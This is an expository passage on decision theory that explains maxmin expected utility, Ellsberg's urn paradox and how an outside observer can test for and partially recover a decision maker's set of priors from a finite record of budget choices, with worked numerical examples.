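# What a finite record of choices reveals about the prior set of a maxmin decision maker

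## What is a maxmin prior set, and what would it mean to recover one from choices?

Decision theory is the study of how people choose, or ought to choose, when they do not know what will happen. In its standard account, the decision maker assigns a probability to every way the world might turn out. Maxmin expected utility is an alternative for someone who has too little information to settle on one assignment. That person keeps a set of assignments, calculates each option's average payoff under each one, and picks the option whose worst average is best. An outsider cannot inspect this set and has to reason back to it from the person's choices, usually only a few.

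### One prior, and where it fails

An orchard owner has to decide one evening whether to cover her trees against frost. The two *states*, or mutually exclusive ways the world might turn out, are frost and no frost. Her options are *acts*, which the theory treats as lists of payoffs, one for each state. Leaving the trees bare yields 0 if frost comes and 100 if it does not. Covering them protects the crop at some expense, so it yields 60 either way. An act with the same payoff in every state is a *hedged act*. We assume for now that payoffs are in units of utility, so they measure how good each outcome is for her.

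A *prior* is one probability distribution over the states. With two states, a single number describes it, here the probability p of frost. An act's expected utility is the average of its payoffs weighted by the prior, which is 100(1 − p) for bare trees and 60 for covered ones. If she maximizes expected utility, she covers the trees when p is above 0.4 and leaves them bare when it is below. So a neighbour who knows the payoffs and sees her cover the trees can conclude that her p is at least 0.4.

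The philosopher Frank Ramsey and the statistician Leonard Savage built a theory of personal probability on this kind of inference. To find out which of two events a person thinks more likely, offer her the same prize on either and see which she takes. In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, described a case in which the method breaks down. Urn I holds 100 red and black balls in a ratio entirely unknown to you. Urn II holds exactly 50 of each. A winning bet pays $100 and a losing one nothing. An observer who has no idea what you know about the urns asks you for four comparisons:

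- red from urn I, or black from urn I?
- red from urn II, or black from urn II?
- red from urn I, or red from urn II?
- black from urn I, or black from urn II?

According to Ellsberg, most people are indifferent between betting on red and betting on black within either urn, but prefer urn II for a bet on either colour. His own evidence was informal, but he cited a nearly identical experiment by John Chipman that strongly supported the finding.

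Let r be the probability of drawing red from urn I and q the probability of drawing red from urn II. Preferring urn II for red requires q > r. Preferring urn II for black requires 1 − q > 1 − r, or q < r. No pair of probabilities satisfies both. Changing the prize or the decision maker's attitude to money would not remove the contradiction, because all the bets have the same two outcomes.

If the observer had stopped after the two questions about colour, the answers would not have shown whether the person assigned probabilities at all. Indifference between red and black fits expected utility with a probability of one half for each colour, but somebody who looked only at the worst outcome of each bet would also be indifferent. Ellsberg called it hasty to infer equal probabilities from this indifference.

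### The maxmin rule

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, took up the urns and proposed an explanation, which reached its journal version in 1989. The subject knows too little about the urn of unknown composition to form one prior. She therefore considers a set of priors, and being averse to uncertainty she values each bet at its minimal expected utility over the set. Write Π for this *prior set*. The value of an act f is

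V(f) = min over π in Π of Σₛ π(s) · u(f(s)),

where f(s) is the payoff of f in state s, u is the utility of that payoff, π(s) is the probability that the prior π gives to s, and the sum runs over all states. She prefers f to g when V(f) is higher than V(g). A member of Π at which an act reaches its lowest expected utility is a *minimizing prior* for that act.

In the orchard example, let Π contain every probability of frost from 0.2 to 0.5. Another act, renting heaters, pays 80 after a frost, when surviving fruit is expensive, and 40 otherwise.

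| Act | Payoff if frost | Payoff if no frost | Expected utility at p = 0.2 | Expected utility at p = 0.5 | Minimizing prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave bare | 0 | 100 | 80 | 50 | p = 0.5 |
| Rent heaters | 80 | 40 | 48 | 60 | p = 0.2 |

Bare trees are worth 50 and heaters 48, so between these two she leaves the trees bare. She uses a different forecast for each, treating frost as fairly likely when she evaluates bare trees and as unlikely when she evaluates heaters, because heaters are a poor buy if the night is mild. Covering the trees is worth 60 under every prior, so every prior is minimizing for it, and she uses covers if they are available.

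The *upper probability* of an event is the highest probability that any member of Π gives it, and the *lower probability* is the lowest. For frost they are 0.5 and 0.2. In Ellsberg's case, suppose that red from urn I has a lower probability of 0.4 and an upper probability of 0.6, while every prior gives red from urn II a probability of 0.5. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, a bet on either colour is worth 0.4 from urn I and 0.5 from urn II, which accounts for all four answers.

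Another of Ellsberg's examples shows how this rule differs from looking only at the worst payoff. A single urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". Any of these bets can lose, so a person who looked only at the worst payoff would be indifferent among them. The maxmin rule can explain the choices if the prior set contains every prior that gives red probability 1/3 and black anything from 0 to 2/3. The lowest probability of red is then 1/3, compared with 0 for black, and the lowest probability of "black or yellow" is 2/3, compared with 1/3 for "red or yellow". Ellsberg wrote down this same set of distributions but had a different decision rule in mind. Under his rule, which also fits these choices, people act as if the worst outcomes were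 somewhat more likely than their best estimates indicate.

With two states, the upper and lower probability of one state describe the prior set completely. With three or more, the upper and lower probabilities of all events may not. Gilboa and Schmeidler noted that a prior set can be strictly smaller than the collection of all priors that respect its lower probabilities. For example, suppose there are three states and two people. The first person's prior set contains every prior that gives each state between 0.2 and 0.5. The second person's contains only (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), (0.2, 0.5, 0.3), (0.3, 0.2, 0.5) and their weighted averages. An act that pays 0, 100 and 50 in the three states is worth 35 to the first person, whose set includes the prior (0.5, 0.2, 0.3), and 40 to the second. Given a choice between this act and a sure 37, the first person would take the 37 and the second would take the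 act. An observer who recorded only bets on events could not detect this difference, because both people have the same upper and lower probability for every event.

The formula follows from a theorem about preferences. The usual independence axiom requires that mixing two acts with the same third act never reverses their ranking. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only when the third act is constant, since mixing with an uncertain act can cancel out some of the uncertainty. They add an axiom of uncertainty aversion, which says that if a person is indifferent between two acts, a mixture of them is at least as good as either. Urn I illustrates why someone might accept this axiom. If a fair coin tossed after the draw decides which colour wins, the chance of winning is one half whichever ball comes out, so the mixture is worth 0.5 although each bet alone is worth 0.4. Together with more standard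 conditions, such as transitivity and continuity, these axioms hold exactly when the formula reproduces the person's preferences for some utility function and closed, convex prior set. An observer who knows the person's complete ranking of all acts can identify that set uniquely.

"Convex" means that the set contains every weighted average of its members, and here it is partly a convention. An average of two priors never gives an act a lower expected utility than both of them do, so adding these averages to the set changes no choice. For example, choice data can't distinguish an orchard owner who entertains only the probabilities 0.2 and 0.5 from one who entertains every probability from 0.2 to 0.5.

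### From choices back to the set

Economists use the term *revealed preference* for the problem of working backwards from a record of choices to the preferences that could have produced it. Echenique (2019), in *New Developments in Revealed Preference Theory*, sets up the problem with a finite list of a consumer's purchases and the prices at which they were made. A theory can account for the list if it allows at least one utility function that makes every purchase the best one the consumer could afford. In a *budget choice* under uncertainty, the goods are payoffs in different states, and the person decides how much payoff to buy for each state at given prices. Other records list the *menu* of options available on each occasion and the option the person chose.

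Sydney Afriat proved the central result in this field in 1967. Bundle A is revealed preferred to bundle B if the consumer bought A when B was affordable. Afriat showed that a consumer who always wants at least a little more of something could have produced the record exactly when chains of these comparisons never form a contradictory cycle. He also showed that any record that passes this test can be explained by a concave utility function, roughly one with diminishing returns. So if the consumer's true utility is not concave, we can't learn that from purchase data of this kind.

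A prior set *fits* a record if every recorded choice is optimal under maxmin with that set. Testing maxmin means checking whether any prior set fits the record, while recovery means finding all the sets that do. *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2019) observes that revealed-preference work has mostly built tests and has discussed recovery only as bounding the possible preferences, while decision theorists who discuss identification usually assume they can observe the person's full ranking. *Revealed Bayesian Persuasion* (2025), a recent paper on a sender who chooses what information to show somebody else, gives a test and then describes the utility functions that fit the data. For instance, if some action never occurs in the data, a utility function that fits will still fit however far that action's utility is lowered.

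Ellsberg's urns illustrate the difference between testing maxmin and recovering the prior set. Suppose the probability of red from urn I ranges from a to b in the prior set, and the probability of red from urn II is one half. A bet on red from urn I is then worth a, and a bet on black is worth 1 − b. Indifference between the colours implies a = 1 − b, and the preference for urn II implies that a is below one half. Every interval of positive width centred on one half fits these choices, including the whole range from 0 to 1. The four answers are therefore consistent with maxmin, but they determine only the centre of the interval and that its width is positive.

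Even that much relies on the person reporting her indifference. An observer who sees only which bet she takes learns less because, as Chambers and colleagues stress, she may be equally happy with the bet she turned down. Indifference among all options would explain any record. In the urn case, her picks also fit a single prior of one half if every comparison was a tie that she happened to break towards urn II, so Ellsberg's contradiction disappears. It returns if the observer raises the prize on urn I slightly and she still picks urn II for both colours, provided that she prefers more money to less. Some assumption of this kind about the person is unavoidable.

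The econometrician Charles Manski has studied inference of this form for decades. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, summarizes it as assumptions plus data giving conclusions. An unknown is *partially identified* when the two together rule out some of its logically possible values but leave more than one. The remaining values form the *identified set*. His standard illustration is missing data, which Manski (2003), in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*, works out in detail. Suppose that 80% of the people in a survey answer a yes-or-no question and half of those say yes. Sampling error aside, the share of yes in the whole population is then at least 40%, if all the nonrespondents would have said no, and at most 60%, if they would all have said yes. Surveying more people in the same way does not narrow the range. Assuming that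 nonrespondents would say yes at the same rate as respondents gives exactly 50%, but that precision comes from the assumption. Stronger assumptions make an inference less credible, a trade-off that Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility.

He has applied the same approach to choice. The survey *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) covers his 2007 work on predicting how a population would choose from menus that nobody has observed. He left utility functions unspecified, assumed only that people's preference orderings are independent of the menus they faced, and obtained bounds by linear programming.

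For a maxmin decision maker, the identified set is the collection of all prior sets that fit the record under the stated assumptions. In the urn example, its members are the intervals centred on one half. Manski separates identification from sample size by asking what would remain unknown if the data grew without limit. This helps distinguish two sources of ignorance in a finite record of choices. Some prior sets remain in the collection only because the decision maker has not yet been offered a menu that could rule them out. Other uncertainty would remain after any number of menus. For example, no menu can distinguish a decision maker who entertains two probabilities from one who also entertains everything between them.

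*Partially Identified Ambiguity* (Lim 2026) uses a similar phrase with a different meaning. There, the decision maker's own data leave a parameter unidentified, and her prior set reflects that gap. Lim asks whether she should update on her data before applying the worst-case rule.

Here the observer is the one with limited data, and may want to learn whether the person has more than one prior, what the upper or lower probability of a particular event is, or what the full shape of Π is. A finite record may settle some of these without settling the others, so the question is which features of the prior set it can settle.

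## Which prior sets fit the same budget choices when payoffs are valued linearly?

The four answers about Ellsberg's urns determine only the centre of an interval, partly because the person gives nothing up when she picks the urn she prefers. In a budget choice, spending more on one state leaves her less for the others. For example, suppose a trader buys contracts on an election with three candidates. There are three states, one for each possible winner, and each contract pays 1 if its candidate wins and nothing otherwise. If she holds five contracts on state 2 and five on state 3, her act is (0, 5, 5). She may also sell contracts she does not own, which can make her payoff in a state negative.

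We assume that the trader is risk-neutral, meaning that she values payoffs linearly, so 10 is twice as good as 5. We also assume that the observer knows this. If she knew the probabilities, she would consider only the average payoff. Recovering the prior set is harder when the observer does not know her attitude to risk.

Dividing the prices of the three contracts by their sum gives *normalized prices*, which add up to one as probabilities do. One contract on each state then costs 1 in total and pays 1 whoever wins. So the normalized cost of an act is also the sure payoff that the trader could have bought with the same money. Write qᵏ for the normalized prices on occasion k, xᵏ for the act she chose, and qᵏ · xᵏ for its cost, which is the sum over states of price times payoff. Suppose the record contains two choices:

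| Occasion | Normalized prices | Chosen act | Cost at these prices | Cost at the other occasion's prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) | (0, 5, 5) | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) | (5, 0, 5) | 2 | 4 |

Each time, the trader bought nothing on the state whose contract was expensive, and each time she could have had a sure 2 instead.

### A test that uses only prices and chosen acts

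Chambers, Echenique and Saito (2016), in *Testing theories of financial decision making*, worked out when a record of this kind fits maxmin. According to their Theorem 2, some prior set fits if and only if, for every pair of occasions k and l,

qᵏ · xᵏ ≤ qˡ · xᵏ.

This condition means that no act the trader chose would have been cheaper at the prices of another occasion. The record above satisfies it, since each act cost 2 when she chose it and would have cost 4 on the other occasion.

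To prove that a record with this property fits, they treat the normalized prices as priors. Let Π be the *convex hull* of the price vectors, which is the set of all their weighted averages. Including the averages does not change an act's worst expected payoff, so for xᵏ it is the smallest of the numbers qˡ · xᵏ. By the inequality, that is qᵏ · xᵏ, so the trader values xᵏ at its cost. Any other act y that she could have afforded on the same occasion costs at most qᵏ · xᵏ. Because qᵏ is one of her priors, the worst expected payoff of y is at most its cost qᵏ · y, so she does not prefer y to xᵏ.

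To see why a record that violates the inequality can't fit, suppose the trader had chosen (5, 0, 0) on occasion 1, buying five contracts on state 1 at 0.6 each. This act cost 3 then and would have cost only 1 on occasion 2. Because she chose it over a sure payoff of 3, every prior in her set must give state 1 a probability of at least 0.6. But on occasion 2, she could have given up a sure payoff of 0.2 for a contract on state 1, raising her expected payoff by at least 0.4 under every prior. Nothing limited the size of this trade, so she could have improved on whatever she chose on occasion 2.

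The paper's proof applies not only to maxmin but to any preferences with two properties, as long as the person can always find a slightly better act close to any given one. *Homotheticity* means that multiplying two acts by the same positive number leaves their ranking unchanged, and *translation invariance* means that adding the same sure payment to both does too. If xᵏ cost less at the prices qˡ than at qᵏ, we could shrink xˡ until it pays almost nothing in any state, then add a sure payment between the two costs of xᵏ. The two properties imply that the person would still be willing to choose the resulting act at qˡ, where xᵏ costs less than the new act, so she must prefer the new act to xᵏ. But at qᵏ the new act costs less than xᵏ, so she must also prefer xᵏ to the new act, which is a contradiction.

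If a record fits some preferences with the two properties, even preferences that violate Gilboa and Schmeidler's axiom of uncertainty aversion, then it also fits maxmin. Chambers and colleagues therefore conclude that financial data cannot detect uncertainty aversion in people who value payoffs linearly. Similarly, in Afriat's theorem, assuming concave utility adds no restriction that purchases could violate. An observer who assumes maxmin can still ask which prior sets fit the record.

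### The smallest and largest sets that fit

The convex hull of the prices is one set that fits. The first-order condition for an optimal choice gives the others. As Echenique points out, this condition is enough to identify an optimum when preferences are convex, as maxmin preferences with linear payoffs are. When the value function is smooth, the condition requires the rates at which the person is willing to exchange payoffs between states to match the price ratios. The maxmin value has kinks where several priors tie for the lowest expected payoff, and there each minimizing prior gives its own exchange rates. More generally, the possible slopes of a convex function at a point are the solutions of its dual problem at that point, a fact that *When cooperation is beneficial to all agents* (2026) uses in a proof. For a maxmin decision maker, these slopes are the minimizing priors, so an act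 is optimal on an unrestricted budget exactly when the normalized prices are one of its minimizing priors.

An elementary argument also shows that any prior set Π that fits must contain the price vector qᵏ. Suppose, for example, that no prior in the trader's set gives state 1 a probability above 0.5, although contracts on state 1 sell for 0.6. If she sells one contract and uses the money to buy a sure payoff of 0.6, she gains at least 0.1 in expected payoff under every prior. Adding this trade would improve any act she holds, so her choice was not optimal. Whenever qᵏ lies outside a closed, convex Π, a plane separates the two, so a similar trade exists and Π does not fit.

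The trader could also have spent her budget on the sure payoff qᵏ · xᵏ. Since she preferred xᵏ or was indifferent, no prior in Π can give xᵏ a lower expected payoff than that. Conversely, if Π contains qᵏ and none of its members gives xᵏ an expected payoff below qᵏ · xᵏ, then xᵏ is worth exactly its cost, and the argument used for the convex hull shows that nothing affordable was better. So Π fits the record if and only if, for every occasion k,

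- Π contains qᵏ, and
- every π in Π satisfies π · xᵏ ≥ qᵏ · xᵏ.

The priors that satisfy one such inequality form a *half-space*, the part of the space of priors on one side of a plane. The smallest set that fits is the convex hull of the prices. The largest is the set of priors that lie in every half-space. Any closed, convex set that contains the smallest and lies inside the largest also fits, so these two sets determine the identified set. The inequality in Theorem 2 requires every price vector to lie in every half-space, because otherwise no set could meet both conditions.

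Each choice therefore reveals that the normalized prices qᵏ are a minimizing prior for the chosen act xᵏ. Π may also contain other priors on the plane π · xᵏ = qᵏ · xᵏ. These would be minimizing too, and the choice would look the same with or without them.

A hedged choice is less informative because every prior minimizes the expected payoff of a hedged act, so the act's half-space excludes no priors. Suppose the trader had bought (2, 2, 2) on both occasions at the same prices as before. The observer would still know that her set contains (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.6, 0.2), but the largest set that fits would be the set of all priors.

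### Three states and two choices

In the actual record the acts were uneven, so they do limit how large the prior set can be. Write π₁, π₂ and π₃ for the probabilities of the three states. The act (0, 5, 5) has an expected payoff of 5(1 − π₁), which must be at least 2, so no prior in the set can give state 1 more than 0.6. The act (5, 0, 5) limits state 2 to 0.6 in the same way, and these are the only outer limits. The largest set contains (0.5, 0.5, 0), under which state 3 is impossible, and (0, 0, 1), under which it is certain. The smallest set consists of the weighted averages of the two price vectors, all of which give state 3 a probability of exactly 0.2.

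| Feature of the prior set | In the smallest set | In the largest set |
|---|---|---|
| Lower probability of state 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Upper probability of state 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Lower probability of state 2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Upper probability of state 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Lower probability of state 3 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Upper probability of state 3 | 0.2 | 1 |

The record determines the upper probabilities of states 1 and 2 exactly, because each chosen act was a bet against one of those states. It reveals very little about state 3. The trader may be sure that its probability is 0.2, or she may have no idea what it is.

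Her other choices can depend on which of these sets she has. The new act (0, 0, 10) is worth 2 to her if she has the smallest set and 0 if she has the largest, so she would choose it over a sure 1 in the first case but not in the second. Sets of intermediate size produce every value between 0 and 2. The observer can predict only that she would choose any sure payment above 2 over the act. The uncertainty is greater for (10, 10, 0), a bet against state 3, whose value could be anything from 0 to 8.

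Some acts have the same value under every set that fits. The act (0, 10, 10) is worth 4 because it is twice (0, 5, 5), which the trader valued at 2, and (5, 10, 10) is worth 7 because it adds a sure 5 to (0, 5, 5). For any new act, the highest possible value is its lowest cost at any of the recorded prices. The lowest possible value is its minimum expected payoff over the largest set that fits, which linear programming can find. This lower limit is also the value of the best package of a sure payment and positive multiples of recorded acts that together pay no more than the new act in any state. The trader must value the new act at least as highly as any such package. For example, (0, 6, 10) pays at least as much in every state as 1.2 copies of (0, 5, 5), so it is worth at least 2.4. It is worth at most 3.2, its cost at the prices of occasion 1.

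If we also assume that the trader always values a little more payoff in any state, the largest set shrinks slightly, because every prior in her set must then give every state a positive probability. Chambers and colleagues note that any record that passes their test fits some set with this property. When all prices are positive, the convex hull is one such set. The assumption excludes only the extreme cases, so her upper probability for state 3 could still be 0.99 and her lower probability 0.01.

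The inner limit, however, depends heavily on the trader's freedom to sell as many contracts as she likes. If she had a single prior and the normalized prices differed from it, some trade would cost nothing and have a positive expected payoff. She would want to make that trade on an unlimited scale, so no finite act would be optimal. A single prior can therefore fit only if the normalized prices are the same on every occasion, and the observer could reject it after seeing any two finite trades at different normalized prices. But a real trader runs out of credit, and experimenters do not usually let their subjects end up owing money. When her selling is limited in these ways, the observer can infer little about her priors from the fact that she stopped at a finite trade.

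### Payoffs that cannot fall below zero

Many studies of budget choices require payoffs to be zero or more, as Echenique does throughout his survey. If we impose this on the trader's record, a single prior fits it after all. Suppose she considers all three candidates equally likely. On occasion 1, contracts on states 2 and 3 cost 0.2 each, compared with 0.6 for state 1, so she spends everything on states 2 and 3 and does not care how she divides the money. The act (0, 5, 5) is therefore one of her best choices, as is (5, 0, 5) on occasion 2. She would like to sell contracts on the expensive state, but that would make her payoff there negative. Under this prior, (0, 0, 10) is worth 3.33, which is outside the range from 0 to 2 that held without the restriction.

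Only half of Theorem 2 holds under the restriction. If a record passes the test, the convex hull of the prices still fits, because removing options the person did not choose leaves her choice optimal. But a record can fail the test and still fit maxmin. Suppose there are two states and she gives each a probability of 0.5. She spends her whole budget on state 1 when its normalized price is 0.4, and again when it is 0.2. Both choices maximize her expected payoff, but they violate the inequality because the act she chose at 0.4 would have been cheaper at 0.2.

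With two states, the correct conditions are easy to derive. Let Π contain every probability of state 1 from a to b, so that a is its lower and b its upper probability. Let q be the normalized price of state 1, and suppose that the budget would buy a sure payoff of m. If the person spends everything on state 1, she receives m/q there and nothing in state 2. Her worst prior is then a, so the act is worth am/q. Spending everything on state 2 is worth (1 − b)m/(1 − q), and hedging is worth m. Among acts that pay more in state 1 than in state 2, her value changes at a constant rate as she moves along the budget line, and the same holds on the other side of the hedged act. One of these three acts is therefore always optimal. Comparing their values shows that

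- spending everything on state 1 is optimal when q ≤ a,
- hedging is optimal when a ≤ q ≤ b, and
- spending everything on state 2 is optimal when q ≥ b.

Now suppose that the observer sees one choice of each kind:

| Normalized price of state 1 | Choice | Implication |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Everything on state 1 | The lower probability is at least 0.1 |
| 0.3 | Hedge | The lower probability is at most 0.3 and the upper at least 0.3 |
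| 0.7 | Everything on state 2 | The upper probability is at most 0.7 |

The lower probability of state 1 is in [0.1, 0.3] and the upper probability is in [0.3, 0.7]. Every pair of values in these ranges fits the choices. The person's prior set might contain every probability from 0.1 to 0.7, or only 0.3. If it contains only 0.3, she is indifferent among all the ways of spending her budget when the normalized price is 0.3, and she happened to choose the hedge.

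If she could have sold contracts without limit, the same three choices would have revealed her prior set exactly. Take m = 1, so that at the price of 0.1 she bought ten contracts on state 1 and received the act (10, 0). She could have sold one contract on state 2 for 0.9 and bought nine more on state 1, giving her (19, −1). That act is worth 20a − 1, and the one she chose is worth 10a, so declining this trade would have shown that a is at most 0.1. She also weakly preferred (10, 0) to hedging, so a is at least 0.1. The corresponding calculation at the price of 0.7 gives b = 0.7. When payoffs cannot be negative, the observer can't infer these exact values, because the constraint may be the only reason she stopped at zero.

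The hedged choice supplies the only inner limit in this example. Without it, every interval between 0.1 and 0.7 would fit, and so would every single prior in that range. Choices that put everything on one state also reveal little about attitudes to risk when the person has one prior. Chambers and Gerasimou (2023) proved in *Non-Diversified Portfolios with Subjective Expected Utility* that if a finite record of such choices fits a risk-averse person whose prior gives every state a positive probability, it also fits people with the same prior who are indifferent to risk or who seek it. The observer could not tell from these choices alone whether the person values payoffs linearly.

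If a person hedges at two different prices, no single prior can explain both choices. If she hedges at 0.3 and again at 0.4, her lower probability must be at most 0.3 and her upper probability at least 0.4. *Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) describes how a maxmin decision maker's indifference curves, which join acts she considers equally good, have a kink at hedged acts, so hedging remains optimal over a range of prices. A person who has a single prior and values payoffs linearly has straight indifference curves, so she is willing to hedge only when the normalized prices equal her prior.

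An observer can also rule out a single prior without seeing any hedged choices. Dembo and colleagues give a version of Ellsberg's problem in which state 2 has a known probability of 1/3, while states 1 and 3 share the remaining 2/3 in an unknown proportion. A person makes two choices. State 2 has the middle price in both, while state 1 is the cheapest in one and state 3 is the cheapest in the other. Each time, she buys the largest payoff in state 2, a smaller one in the cheapest state and the smallest in the most expensive state. If she had a single prior and preferred better chances of higher payoffs, she would buy more in state 2 than in a cheaper state only if she thought the cheaper state less likely. States 1 and 3 would then each need a probability below 1/3, which is impossible because their probabilities add up to 2/3.

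A numerical example shows, by Theorem 2, that maxmin can account for such choices. Suppose the person chooses (6, 9, 3) at normalized prices (1/6, 1/3, 1/2) and (3, 9, 6) at normalized prices (1/2, 1/3, 1/6). Each act costs 5.5 at its own prices and 6.5 at the others, so the convex hull of the two price vectors is a prior set that fits both choices. Every prior in it gives state 2 a probability of 1/3, as the problem's description requires, and the probability of state 1 ranges from 1/6 to 1/2.

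If there are more than two states and payoffs can't be negative, the three rules for two states give way to a formula. By the minimax theorem, the best value that the person can obtain from her budget is

m · min over π in Π of max over s of π(s)/q(s),

and a prior set fits if every chosen act is worth this much. Given any one prior, she would do best to spend everything on the state with the highest ratio of probability to price. The formula uses the prior in her set under which even this purchase is as poor as possible. In the trader's record, m is 2. If the three candidates are equally likely, the highest ratio on occasion 1 is (1/3)/0.2, so the best she can achieve is 3.33, which is what (0, 5, 5) is worth.

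### Beliefs revealed at an act

Economists had a related idea before anyone stated Theorem 2. Rigotti, Shannon and Strzalecki (2008), in *Subjective Beliefs and ex ante Trade*, wanted to know when people with uncertain beliefs would gain from trading with each other. They needed a definition of belief that would apply to many kinds of preferences, including maxmin, and they characterized it in terms of market behaviour. A prior P belongs to the beliefs revealed at an act f if

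P · g ≥ P · f for every act g that the person likes at least as much as f.

Ghirardato and Siniscalchi (2018), in *Risk Sharing in the Small and in the Large*, interpret P as a list of normalized prices, so the condition means that anything at least as good as f costs at least as much as f. Galanis (2021), in *Dynamic consistency, valuable information and subjective beliefs*, describes P as prices at which someone who holds f would not want to trade. He reports that Rigotti and colleagues gave two alternative definitions, one based on unwillingness to trade and the other on willingness to trade, and proved that all three definitions coincide for acts with a positive payoff in every state.

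For a maxmin decision maker who values payoffs linearly, the beliefs revealed at such an act are its minimizing priors. Every prior is minimizing at a hedged act, so the revealed beliefs make up the entire prior set, but an uneven act may have just one minimizing prior. In an example from *Financial Complexity and Trade* (Galanis, 2018), an investor holds 5 in each of three states, and his prior set is the convex hull of (0.2, 0.6, 0.2), (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) and (0.3, 0.5, 0.2). At any prices in this triangle he would prefer to keep what he has. Another investor holds the same act but has a prior set running from (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) to (0.3, 0.4, 0.3). The two sets have no prior in common, so the investors can find a trade that both prefer to their sure 5. One such trade leaves the first investor with (1.8, 7.5, 4.5), which has expected payoffs of 5.76, 5.16 and 5.19 under the three corners of his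 prior set. Only (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) is now a minimizing prior, so it is the only belief revealed at his new act.

A hedged act reveals the investor's whole set under the definition, which considers every price at which he would refuse to trade. A budget choice shows the observer only one price, which is why hedged choices were the less informative ones earlier. If the investor chooses (5, 5, 5) at a single set of prices, the observer learns one point in the triangle that belongs to his set, but nothing about where the set's edges are. If the investor chooses (1.8, 7.5, 4.5) at the prices (0.2, 0.4, 0.4), the observer again learns one point, and also that no prior in the set gives this act an expected payoff below 5.16.

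The definition needs more care when an act pays nothing in some state and payoffs cannot be negative. Galanis restricts some of his results to strictly positive acts because additional prices can support an act at this boundary. Suppose there are two states and a person's lower probability for state 1 is 0.2. If she has put everything on state 1, she will keep that act at any normalized price for state 1 up to 0.2. A price of 0.1 therefore satisfies the definition, although no prior in her set gives state 1 so low a probability. For the same reason, a person who spends everything on state 1 at a price of 0.1 reveals only that her lower probability for that state is at least 0.1. Ghirardato and Siniscalchi write "supporting probabilities" instead of "beliefs" because they make weaker assumptions about preferences, but their term suits this case too.

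## How is maxmin tested when risk aversion is unknown, and what have experiments found?

Most people would accept a slightly lower average payoff for a steadier one. When someone buys similar payoffs in every state, she may be protecting herself against not knowing the probabilities, or she may simply dislike risk. We could rule out risk aversion if we knew that she valued payoffs linearly. We now drop that assumption and suppose only that her utility function u is increasing and concave, so an extra dollar is never worth more to her when she is richer. Payoffs are nonnegative amounts of money.

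### One choice, many possible probabilities

Suppose there are two states, contracts on them cost the same, and the person chooses (2, 8). If moving a little money from one state to the other had made her better off, she would have moved it. So under her minimizing prior, a little more spending on either state must add the same expected utility:

π₁ · u′(2) / q₁ = π₂ · u′(8) / q₂.

Here u′(x) is her *marginal utility*, the value of a little extra money when her payoff is x. The observer knows the prices, but this first-order condition determines only the products of probability and marginal utility. The same choice therefore implies a different probability under each utility function:

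| Utility function | Marginal utility at 2, as a multiple of that at 8 | Implied probability of state 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 0.5 |
| Square root | 2 | 0.33 |
| Logarithm | 4 | 0.2 |
| −1/x | 16 | 0.06 |

All of these are upper probabilities. The act pays less in state 1, so its expected utility is lowest under the prior that makes state 1 most likely. Whatever the utility function, marginal utility at 2 is at least as high as at 8, so the upper probability of state 1 is at most 0.5. More generally, let q, a and b again be the normalized price of state 1 and its lower and upper probability. For acts with a positive payoff in both states,

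- if the chosen act pays less in state 1, then b ≤ q, and
- if the chosen act pays more in state 1, then a ≥ q.

When risk aversion is unknown, each uneven choice gives only a bound, rather than the equality it would give with linear payoffs. The observer can't tell how far the true value is from that bound.

If a person chooses a hedged act and her utility function is smooth, marginal utility is the same in both states and cancels out, so a ≤ q ≤ b however much she dislikes risk. Hedging at two different prices would then show that she has more than one prior. This inference can fail if her utility function is concave but has kinks. Suppose she needs $6 to pay her rent and values each dollar below that 1.6 times as much as each dollar above it. With a single prior that gives state 1 a probability of 0.3, she would choose (6, 6) at normalized prices of both 0.3 and 0.4. A single prior can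 explain any finite record that consists only of hedged acts, because the utility function can have a kink at every payoff she received. Hedging is therefore evidence of several priors only if the observer has some reason to rule out such kinks.

Uneven acts can reveal more when their payoffs overlap. Consider four choices by someone whose utility function is smooth:

| Price of state 1 relative to state 2 | Chosen act |
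|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 4) |
| 1 | (4, 8) |
| 2 | (2, 8) |
| 1/8 | (4, 2) |

Let B = b/(1 − b) be the odds of state 1 under its upper probability. By the first-order condition, the first choice implies that u′(2)/u′(4) = 1/B, the second that u′(4)/u′(8) = 1/B, and the third that u′(2)/u′(8) = 2/B. The third ratio is the product of the other two, so 2/B = 1/B². This gives B = 1/2 and an upper probability of 1/3, and implies that marginal utility is twice as high at 2 as at 4. The fourth act pays more in state 1, so its minimizing prior uses the lower probability. The first-order condition then gives odds of 1/4 and a lower probability of 0.2. The observer has recovered the whole prior set from four choices without assuming a formula for utility. If kinks were possible, the observer would have to compare slightly different payoffs and would get bounds instead of exact values.

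An observer who assumes a formula for utility needs fewer choices. One popular formula is *constant relative risk aversion*, in which the marginal utility of a payoff x is x raised to the power −α. Suppose a person has a single prior and chooses (2, 8) at equal prices and (1, 16) when state 1 costs twice as much as state 2. When the relative price doubled, the ratio of her state 2 payoff to her state 1 payoff rose from 4 to 16, which implies that α is 0.5 and that her probability for state 1 is 1/3. Chambers and colleagues prove that if a record fits this formula with a single prior, only one value of α and one prior fit, except in records without enough variation. They prove the same for *constant absolute risk aversion*, in which adding a fixed sum to every payoff never changes how a person ranks two acts. The precision comes from the formula, as Manski's Law of Decreasing Credibility would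 lead us to expect. A person with a different utility function could make the same two choices and have a different prior.

### The exact test for two states

Some records fit no combination of prior set and concave utility function. Suppose a person chooses (1, 3) when the normalized price of state 1 is 0.4, and later, with a larger budget, (30, 10) when it is 0.6. The first choice implies that her upper probability for state 1 is at most 0.4, and the second that her lower probability is at least 0.6. The choices still pass Afriat's test, because she could not have afforded (30, 10) on the first occasion. Some non-maxmin utility function over acts therefore explains them both.

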